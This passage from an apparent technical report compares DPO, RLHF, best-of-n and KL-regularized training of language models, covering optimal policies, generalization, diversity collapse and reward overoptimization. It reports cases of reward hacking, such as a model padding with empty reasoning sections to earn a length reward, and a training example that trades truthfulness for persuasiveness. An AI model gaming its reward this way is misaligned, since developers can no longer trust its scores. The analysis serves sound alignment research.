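DPO moves in the wrong direction only when the mix of pairs is lopsided. If the other two pairs are equally common, middle–worst pairs must make up more than about 65% of the data. Pairs drawn from this reference policy would be evenly mixed, so DPO would improve the mean reward, though by less than reinforcement learning would. The harmful case therefore requires comparisons that came from another source or that someone selected unevenly.

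Two-stage RLHF also has this advantage only if its reward model is more flexible than DPO's implicit one. If the reward model could express only the implicit rewards available to DPO, fitting it would produce the same compromise, and reinforcement learning would return the same bad policy.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward during training. It allows only numbers that would not change the best policy for reinforcement learning when β is large. In the example, adding 1.5 to both best and middle lets the loss fit all three reward gaps exactly with θ = −1/(2β), so the result no longer depends on the mix of pairs.

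### Three submodules

The 2022 exchange under Buck Shlegeris's post contains a similar example, which Sam Marks worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. It compares reinforcement learning with filtering. A model combines three submodules:

- A tries to produce output that is both true and persuasive.
- B tries to produce true output and has no effect on persuasiveness.
- C tries to produce persuasive output and has no effect on truth.

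Submodules A, B and C each draw a normally distributed score, and the model has three nonnegative weights that sum to one. Truthfulness is A's weighted score plus B's, and persuasiveness is A's weighted score plus C's. The developers want truthfulness but can measure only persuasiveness. Because A contributes to both, unusually persuasive outputs are also unusually truthful on average, so filtering for persuasiveness improves both.

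Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty shifts all the weight to whichever of A and C has the higher average score. If that is C, truthfulness falls to zero, but if it is A, the problem does not arise.

Suppose the average scores are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, all standard deviations are 1, and the original weights are equal. We can compare filtering, exact tilting and training that changes only the weights.

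| Method | Mean persuasiveness | Mean truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-36 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Exact tilted policy, β = 0.22 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Training the weights, no KL penalty | 2.00 | 0 |
| Training the weights, β = 0.22 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

Exact tilting and filtering both keep the correlation, but training the network's weights loses it, and a KL penalty only reduces this effect. With the same β as the tilted policy, the best available model gives about 54% of the weight to A and 46% to C, so truthfulness still falls below its original level.

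Marks at first did not see how the example could be consistent with the formula for π*, then concluded that the model was not expressive enough to represent the tilted distribution. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed. In the example, truthfulness and persuasiveness trade off because the model cannot raise both at once, whereas filtering draws many samples and picks the best. Christiano added that with a KL penalty, only such a capability limit can cause this mismatch. Without the penalty, the comparison depends on the details of gradient descent, although Christiano thought that the methods seemed quite similar in practice.

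Marks replied that fixed submodules could not produce the tilted distribution even with arbitrary weights, so the requirement that the weights sum to one was not the important limit. Marks also found it plausible that real networks share this limitation, since reweighting a pretrained model's outputs by exp(r/β) could give a strange distribution that fine-tuning would not approximate well.

But Marks gave the example little weight because it treats a network as a collection of fixed capabilities that compete for control, which conflicts with the view of networks as flexible function approximators. Marks also doubted that the example explains the overoptimization people observe, because best-of-n causes overoptimization in practice but not in the example. Both Marks and Christiano were most uneasy about the assumption that using one capability more means using another less. Christiano pointed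 out that this assumption leads directly to the conclusion that fine-tuning increases persuasion and reduces truth, while filtering can improve both.

The example is still a valid counterexample to the claim that a KL penalty always preserves useful correlations. How often real models behave this way depends on how freely training can change their outputs, which the example assumes rather than demonstrates.

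### When rewards and policies have the same limits

A reward model and a policy often start from the same network, so they may have the same limitations. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that if they do, online and offline preference training have the same set of optima, regardless of how many comparisons the data contain or which responses they cover. Reinforcement learning then only recovers DPO's policy, as it does when the reward model and policy share the same features. With a KL penalty to a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the policy class contains the unrestricted DPO optimum.

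This makes the success of online training puzzling, because a reward model contains no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the labels and the pretrained network, and sampling from the policy adds none.

Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, with the same starting model and human comparisons. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on those comparisons, and trained on the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

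| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online and offline DPO took the same number of training steps from the starting model, so extra steps do not explain the gap. A second pass over the offline data raised the smaller model's win rate only to 52.2%. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found a similar pattern in mathematics and instruction following. Online DPO, GRPO and a version of DPO that refreshed its samples less often performed about equally well, and all strongly outperformed offline training.

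Swamy and colleagues suggest that online training helps when judging an answer is easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn a simple reward from few comparisons, and reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same comparisons. On this account, the methods share an optimal policy in theory but learn different policies from a limited number of comparisons.

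Several experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* support this explanation. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model was almost as good at choosing among them as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. This suggests that judging summaries takes a smaller network than writing them.

Two tests also made judging a summary about as hard as writing one. In the first, summaries had at most two words, and online training raised the win rate of offline DPO only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward was the overlap between a summary and a reference text that the model was not given. Judging a summary by this measure requires knowing the reference text, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training did not help here, scoring 0.352 compared with 0.354 for offline DPO.

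These results fit the hypothesis, but both tests changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. Two-word summaries, for example, also leave little room for any method to improve. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others they tested.

### Judging without learning to write

DPO's implicit reward can judge responses well even if the model it comes from rarely writes good ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a policy can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one without making correct responses more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as they were under the reference policy. This factor is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in a trillion samples, a policy whose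 implicit reward judges perfectly may still produce one only once in 45 million.

One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model generated no valid routes, but its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

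Razin and colleagues instead attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for two responses with the same meaning. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training that raises it for one response may leave it unchanged for a paraphrase, or even lower it.

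This weakens the argument by Swamy and colleagues that implicit rewards rank responses badly because they have to encode the ability to generate them. It does not refute their whole explanation, because a policy that ranks responses well but cannot generate good ones is still a poor policy.

### When the reward model and the policy have different limits

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF when the data are unlimited but the networks are limited in what they can represent. It measures success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

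| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains π*** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not contain π*** | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Depends on the networks |

The one-number policy belongs in the lower left cell. A good reward model helps there because reinforcement learning can use it to search for the best available policy under the true reward. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO cannot always match reinforcement learning in this case, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates resemble those of reinforcement learning.

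In the upper right cell, the reward model loses information that DPO could have used. In the lower right, the methods are equal if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy. Online DPO can beat both because its pairs come from the current policy's own responses.

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy usually has a harder task than a reward model. A reward model only has to score complete responses, while a policy must also reflect the value of each unfinished response. That value depends on both the reward and the reference policy, so a reward that depends on a few features can require a policy that depends on many.

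Reward modeling can provably be more accurate than DPO on a task with two-token responses, in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. With n comparisons, the squared error in the fitted reward gaps is of order k log(d)/n for the best reward-model estimator and d/n for DPO. If 100 of 10,000 features matter, DPO's error is roughly eleven times as large, ignoring constants. But the better rate requires searching over possible sets of features, which is generally impractical. For a practical estimator, the guarantee is √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound on DPO's error applies only when n is at least of order d², and in that range the practical guarantee is weaker than DPO's, so the theorem doesn't prove an advantage for the estimator that a developer could run.

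Shi and colleagues ran experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers, reinforcement learning with the true reward outperformed online DPO. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model also learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, particularly when there were few comparisons.

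### Prompts outside the training set

So far, this report has covered which policy a method reaches on its training prompts. The objective averages reward and KL divergence over those prompts only, so a policy could answer any other prompt in any way without changing its score.

The objective constrains the policy almost as little on rare prompts. Suppose one training prompt in a million concerns an unusual topic, and β = 0.1. A policy that is 10 nats from π* on that topic and matches π* everywhere else falls short of the maximum objective by only 0.000001. A real network's behavior on such prompts depends mostly on how the changes training made for other prompts generalize to them.

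Best-of-n samples from the unchanged reference policy and repeats the selection for every new prompt, so the formula for its distribution still holds. It also still guarantees that no response becomes more than n times as likely and that the KL divergence is at most log n. A policy trained with a KL penalty has no similar guarantee on new prompts, because training computes the penalty only on the prompts it uses.

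These limits also prevent best-of-n from carrying over good behavior to new prompts. Suppose the reference policy refuses a new kind of dangerous request 1% of the time. Even with a perfect reward model, best-of-16 can refuse at most 15% of the time, because in the other 85% of cases none of the 16 samples is a refusal. A network trained to refuse similar requests might refuse this one almost every time, or it might fail to recognize the request as dangerous.

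Unlike a trained policy, best-of-n needs the reward model to score responses to the new prompt, where its scores may be less reliable. In experiments with film reviews and a 270-million-parameter model, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found that best-of-n became less reliable on hard prompts as n grew.

Whether a separate reward model generalizes better than DPO's implicit one depends on how the new material differs from the training data. Razin and colleagues trained both types from six language models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on a general preference dataset. The separate reward models were more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses. The implicit ones were at least as accurate on mathematics and code, which differed from the training data more in subject than in wording.

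In the summarization experiments, separate reward models outperformed DPO's implicit reward. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that a separate 1.4-billion-parameter reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.526 for the implicit reward. The separate model also chose better summaries in best-of-n sampling, including when choosing among responses that neither model had trained on.

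### Evidence on how training carries over

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested models on inputs unlike their training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback generalized better than supervised fine-tuning, but its outputs were less varied. Carrying behavior over to new prompts can therefore be a strength of reinforcement learning as well as a weakness that best-of-n sampling avoids.

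DPO can give weak results outside its training data. Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They also trained it on comparisons made from some MMLU-Pro questions and tested it on others.

| Method | Accuracy after training on general data | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
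|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

DPO on general data slightly raised overall accuracy but lowered it in several subjects, including biology, history and law. AuxDPO's advantage was larger after training on general data than after training on questions like those in the test. This is consistent with the idea that DPO's compromises depend too much on which pairs its data contain. But AuxDPO's additional numbers could also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels, and the experiment did not include two-stage RLHF, so it does not establish how much of DPO's weakness came from the limits of the network.

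Supervised fine-tuning, like DPO, trains on fixed responses. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models on one task and tested them on others. All three training recipes that included supervised fine-tuning made the models worse on the whole set of tasks, while all three that used only reinforcement learning improved them. The paper suggests that fine-tuning made the models repeat the training task's answer format, even on tasks that needed a different one.

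More varied data can remove this disadvantage. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the problem in its decision-making tasks to training prompts with fixed wording. When the examples had varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) finds that the source and amount of data matter. With a carefully mixed dataset and as many sampled responses as reinforcement learning used, supervised fine-tuning could generalize better.

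Adding prompts does not always help much, however. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts used for online DPO and had the reward model label the new responses. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. The additional posts came from the same kind of source as the test posts, so they added little variety. A developer worried about unusual requests would need to train the model on such requests or test it on them directly.

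## How training moves the policy and where it stops

Even if a network can represent π* and has plenty of data, training may leave it with a different policy. Reinforcement learning updates depend on the responses the current policy generates, so the probability of rare responses changes slowly. Developers also tend to end a run well before the objective stops improving.

### Learning from the policy's own responses

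Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and each response's probability is proportional to exp(logit). A small step of gradient ascent on the KL-regularized objective changes each logit in proportion to

π(y) × [a(y) − average of a under π], where a(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so the log-ratio is zero and β has no effect. In the four-response example, the logits initially change at rates of −0.38 for A, 0.08 for B, 0.19 for C and 0.11 for D. D has the highest reward, but C's logit rises faster because the policy generates C three times as often. Exact gradient ascent would eventually reach π*, but a run that stops early would not.

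The factor π(y) slows training most when good responses are rare. Suppose answers are either right or wrong and the KL penalty is negligible. Raising the success rate to 50% takes eight times as long from 1% as from 10%, and 76 times as long from 0.1% as from 10%. The optimal policy at β = 0.04 would answer correctly almost every time for all three starting rates.

With sampled responses, the policy may get no useful feedback. If it answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time, all 16 responses in a group will be wrong 98% of the time. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so such a group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every response is correct, as *DAPO* (2025) points out. Its widely copied method for training reasoning models discards both kinds of group and samples until the batch is full. This makes training more efficient, but questions that the policy almost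 never solves still have little influence.

Clipping also slows the rise of rare tokens. With the usual limit of 20% per round, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability from 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, so reaching 0.5 takes about 22 rounds. The limit doesn't effectively restrict increases for a token that already has a probability of 0.9. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which kept the model's outputs more varied. Developers need some control of this kind because the training responses are often slightly out of date. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds that the systems that generate responses and those that train the model can also assign different probabilities to the same token.

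### A reward model can suit one method and not the other

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of reinforcement learning depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the rewards of the policy's likely responses are. They prove that the time needed to raise the mean reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

1 / Var(r)^(1/3)

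where the variance is taken under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, so their variance doesn't affect it. In reinforcement learning, dividing the four rewards by ten makes the first updates a tenth as large. A developer can correct a uniform change of scale by multiplying all the rewards by a constant, but this doesn't help if the reward model separates responses well on some prompts and barely at all on others.

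Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and a gold reward model in place of human judgment. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a sixth reward model by compressing the differences between gold rewards without changing their order. They put all the reward models on a common scale, and the table shows some of them.

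| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy trained on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one proxy even outperformed training on the gold reward. After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures are rough because they come from only a handful of reward models.

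For best-of-n, the compressed reward works as well as the gold reward because both always select the same response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. With a fixed training budget, changing the reward model can therefore reverse which method looks better, even if the true reward and the starting model stay the same.

In a long training run, high reward variance does not make up for inaccuracy in the reward model. With an inaccurate reward model, the gold reward levels off sooner and may then fall, which is why developers usually train for only a few epochs. More accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. The best reward model also depended on the starting model, because a reward model may give clearly different rewards to one model's likely responses but not to another's.

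### Imitating best-of-n or reinforcing it

Developers can train a network towards the best-of-n distribution in two ways. Fine-tuning it on the winning responses minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(π_n ‖ π). Policy gradients with the log-quantile reward, for which best-of-n is optimal, minimize the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_n). Both divergences are zero when the policy matches best-of-n exactly, but they penalize imperfect matches differently.

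Suppose the target distribution returns "New York" and "Los Angeles" 49% of the time each, and "New Angeles" and "Los York" 1% each. The policy can't represent this distribution because it chooses the two words independently. Forward KL is lowest when the policy uses each word half the time, so it returns both real cities, but half of its answers are nonexistent ones. Reverse KL is lowest when the policy returns one real city 95% of the time, a nonexistent one 5% of the time and the other real city almost never.

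Sessa and colleagues compared the two approaches in a summarization experiment with best-of-8 as the target. They trained one policy on each divergence and a third on an equal mixture of both. The mixture was better than either single objective at reducing both divergences. The policy trained by imitation had lower reward quantiles than the other two. All three had the same target, so the differences came from how training approached it.

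The choice of divergence matters less when the network can match the target closely. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that a flexible enough policy can learn a distribution with several peaks using either divergence. They argue that the familiar contrast between spreading and concentrating probability applies to policies that cannot represent the target.

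Replacing the penalty in reinforcement learning with a forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is a different change, because it moves the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum as

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example with β = 1, this policy returns A 16% of the time, B 14%, C 14% and D 56%, while π* returns D only 29% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated a forward KL by accident. If so, a developer could set the intended β and still train towards a policy other than π*.

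### Where the loss of diversity comes from

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. Either the optimal policy is itself narrow, or training has missed a more varied one.

GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize the first explanation. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of only 0.1 makes a response about 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely under the reference policy, so the optimal policy π* gives practically one answer. Correct answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so if that policy favors one of them, π* does too.

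GX-Chen and colleagues count both cases as collapse because they call a target diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. But in the second case, the reference policy already favored some correct answers over others. A model that reached π* would give correct answers no less varied than the reference policy's.

Training can make this imbalance worse. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer 20% of the time, another 10%, and a wrong answer 70%. Each answer has its own logit, and we train by exact gradient ascent without a KL penalty. The first answer's logit initially rises twice as fast as the second's because the policy gives that answer twice as often. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, it gives the first answer 92.5% of the time and the second 6.5%, so their odds have risen from 2 to 1 to about 14 to 1. The KL-regularized optimum π* would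 keep the odds at 2 to 1, because it multiplies the reference probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor. It therefore cannot cause this kind of sharpening, although *SAGE* (2026) attributes it to the way π* multiplies the reference probabilities.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often improves accuracy on a single attempt but lowers the chance of at least one success in several attempts. For right-or-wrong rewards, π* has a higher success rate than the reference policy on every prompt where the reference policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its chance of at least one success in several attempts is also higher. If training lowers that chance on a training prompt, the trained policy differs from π*. On new prompts, poor generalization is another possible cause.

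GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the target doesn't fully explain where training ends up. They asked a 3-billion-parameter model to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally if they were correctly formatted. They repeated the training at several values of β, and all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer. Most of the collapsed runs chose 1, which the original model favored, so the rest must have chosen 2. The odds of 1 to 2 under π* are the same in every run, so runs that collapsed onto opposite answers cannot all have reached π*.

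A KL penalty can counteract this drift if training continues long enough. Nicolicioiu and colleagues simulated a problem with 100 actions and two separate groups of equally rewarded actions. GRPO kept both groups with every positive penalty they tested. A network that cannot represent π* may still collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* predicts that with a small β, such a network will move towards giving one correct answer almost exclusively, because that is the easiest way to avoid wrong ones.

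GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For every response whose reward passes a threshold, MARA replaces the reward with

r(z) + β log[π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

where z is a good response that the reference policy already gives often. All the good responses then have equal probability at the optimum. Many runs on the number task learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. In a test on creative questions, MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model that the researchers had not used in training, at 1.45 compared with 1.32.

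But MARA removes some of the protection that comes from staying near the reference policy. If the reward model badly overrates a response that the reference policy almost never gives, MARA's target makes that response as common as any good one.

### When the reference policy moves

Some developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum, the next round tilts that policy again. After k rounds with the same reward and β,

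π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

which is the optimal policy for a penalty of β/k from the original reference. In the four-response example, two rounds at β = 1 raise D's probability from 5% to 29% and then to 65%. The policy is then 1.65 nats from the original model but only 0.34 from its latest reference. A developer who monitors only the latter figure would miss most of the change.

Repeated best-of-n training compounds in the same way. M rounds match best-of-nᴹ, so a response can become up to nᴹ times as likely.

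Sessa and colleagues used this method, with n = 2, to fine-tune several of Google's open Gemma models. Their reference was a moving average of the policy's weights, and the reward kept rising as training continued, so the final policy depended partly on when they stopped. In one comparison, they replaced the moving average with a reference that they updated every 50 steps. The reward rose at the same rate, but the policy moved significantly further from the original model.

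Resetting the reference can also restart a stalled run. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with β = 0.0001. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so they reset the reference policy and the optimizer when progress stalled or performance fell. For right-or-wrong rewards, π* at this β already puts almost all its probability on correct answers, so tilting it again from a new reference would hardly change it. The gains after a reset therefore suggest that the earlier runs had stopped far from their optimum.

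A reference that moves too quickly can let the policy drift into exploiting the reward. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, address this problem in image generators by adding a second KL penalty, measured from the original model. If the penalty from the moving reference has weight β₁ and the penalty from the original has weight β₂, repeated exact optimization converges to

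π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β₂)

The fixed reference determines where training ends, because without its penalty the policy would keep moving towards the highest-reward responses. The moving reference affects only the speed of each step.

### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have removed the KL penalty entirely. *DAPO* argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may need to move far from its starting point. Without the penalty, and with several other changes to GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Ordinary GRPO scored 30%, but the other changes account for much of the difference.

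*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce an early open reasoning model, lists six projects that dropped the penalty, including Open-Reasoner-Zero, MiMo and Skywork-OR1. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and also reported substantial improvements. The Skywork-OR1 team found that the penalty held the policy so close to the reference that its mathematics score stopped improving. Developers continued to drop the penalty in 2026, in models such as *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which uses a version of DAPO.

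The formula for π* requires a positive β, so it no longer describes these runs. With right-or-wrong rewards, how a run divides probability among the correct answers then depends on the starting weights, the samples and the optimizer.

Stopping early keeps the policy near its starting point but doesn't generally produce a reward-tilted distribution. For the four-response example, the table compares π* with the policy that exact gradient ascent without a penalty reaches when it is stopped at the same mean reward, 1.76.

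| Policy | A | B | C | D | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* at β = 1 | 15% | 24% | 32% | 29% | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent without a penalty | 9% | 19% | 59% | 13% | 0.69 |

The second policy is not optimal for any β. The reference policy produces C three times as often as D. Tilting can only lower that ratio, because D has the higher reward, but gradient ascent has raised it to 4.5.

If each logit instead changed in proportion to the response's reward minus the mean reward, without the factor π(y), stopping after time t would give exactly the tilted policy with β = 1/t. The natural policy gradient algorithm makes this update when every response has its own logit. But Razin and colleagues consider it impractical for language models because it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight.

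The penalty's effect varies across experiments. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and found an average accuracy of 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with the penalty and 54.0% without it. In *APO* (2025), a vision-language model learned to reason faster without the penalty, but its performance later declined and it did worse on general benchmarks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, while setting β = 0.0001 prevented it. Some newer methods keep both the penalty and a moving reference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that such a method achieved up to 6 percentage points higher accuracy than DAPO on AIME problems.

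Checkable rewards reduce the need for a penalty to guard against reward-model errors, but developers can still specify them badly. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes left its reasoning section empty. When given an added reward for length, it sometimes earned that reward by repeating empty sections.

A penalty of the usual size may not prevent such exploitation either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on scores from another language model, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every setting.

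## Measured comparisons of the methods under the same reward

To find out whether the choice of method affects safety, researchers need to change only the method and keep the starting model and reward the same. They also need to compare policies that have been optimized equally hard, which they can judge by either KL divergence from the reference policy or proxy reward. These two measures can give different answers. Few experiments meet all these requirements, and the best-controlled ones measure average quality rather than harm.

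### PPO and best-of-n on one proxy reward

The comparison that later work builds on dates from 2022. Gao and colleagues applied PPO and best-of-n to the same 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human-written answers, and gave both methods the same proxy reward models. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of reinforcement learning runs. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

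Best-of-n: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the first formula, and at 7.4 times under the second. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to start lowering it. Best-of-n's KL divergence grows only with log n, while PPO's grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

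When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward later peaked at a higher level.

One of their best-of-n examples clearly shows overoptimization. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34.

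Gold reward fell under both methods, which suggests a fault in the proxy reward they shared. Gao and colleagues prove that if the gold reward and the proxy's error were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy. They attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Buck Shlegeris cited this result in the 2022 debate about filtering, but doubted that it was much evidence about the long term. LawrenceC replied that the reinforcement learning policy was much further from the original model at equal proxy reward. davidad was more concerned about the difference between a person's quick rating and the verdict of a research group with unlimited time to deliberate, which gold-model experiments leave out.

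### Why equal KL is not equal optimization

KL divergence counts every change in a policy, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose the reference policy opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and the opening has no effect on the reward. A policy that always opens this way has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the reference, with no increase in reward. A policy that raises its share of correct answers from 50% to 100% can do so with a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

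The shortfall formula shows exactly how much of a policy's KL is unnecessary. Suppose a policy π earns the same mean proxy reward as a tilted policy π*. Their objectives then differ only in the KL penalty, and this difference equals β KL(π ‖ π*). Dividing by β gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π ‖ π*)

When a policy has the same mean proxy reward as the tilted policy, its extra KL from the reference policy is therefore its KL from the tilted policy. With normally distributed rewards, for example, best-of-1,000 is 5.91 nats from the reference policy and the tilted policy with the same mean reward is 5.25 nats from it, so best-of-1,000 is 0.66 nats from the tilted policy. A training run that reached the same reward at 20 nats from the reference policy would be 14.75 nats from the tilted policy.

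By this calculation, the PPO policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments were much further from the tilted policy than the best-of-n policies were. Exact optimization, one of the conditions for the methods to be equally safe, clearly did not hold. This is as expected, because the PPO runs had no KL penalty and so did not optimize for a tilted policy. Yet at a given proxy reward, both methods had similar gold rewards, so the distance from the tilted policy had little effect on average quality.

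In the runs with a KL penalty, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. A higher proxy reward at the same KL means that the policy is closer to the tilted policy, which is the shared optimum. Moving closer to it therefore measurably improved only the score that the developers could see, and widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

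Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward suits the safety question better than comparing them at equal KL, because it shows how much true reward each method delivers at the score a developer observes. If training raised the score by breaking its correlation with quality, as in Erik Jenner's example, true reward would be lower at the same proxy reward. A comparison at equal KL would not separate this loss from harmless changes in style. But policies with equal mean scores can still differ in how often they produce extreme scores.

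### Comparing the targets without training a policy

A trained policy can differ from best-of-n because it has a different target or because training missed the target. Aouad and colleagues ruled out the second cause in September 2026 by training only the reward models. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and gave each response a proxy reward r. For best-of-n, they calculated the average result of picking the highest-scoring of n responses from this pool. For KL-regularized reinforcement learning, they weighted each response in proportion to exp(r/β) and calculated the weighted average of the gold rewards.

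Both methods thus used the same texts and scores, and differed only in how they weighted each text. The comparison does not depend on an optimizer, on what a network can represent or on how training generalizes to new prompts. If the two targets behaved very differently on average, the difference would appear here.

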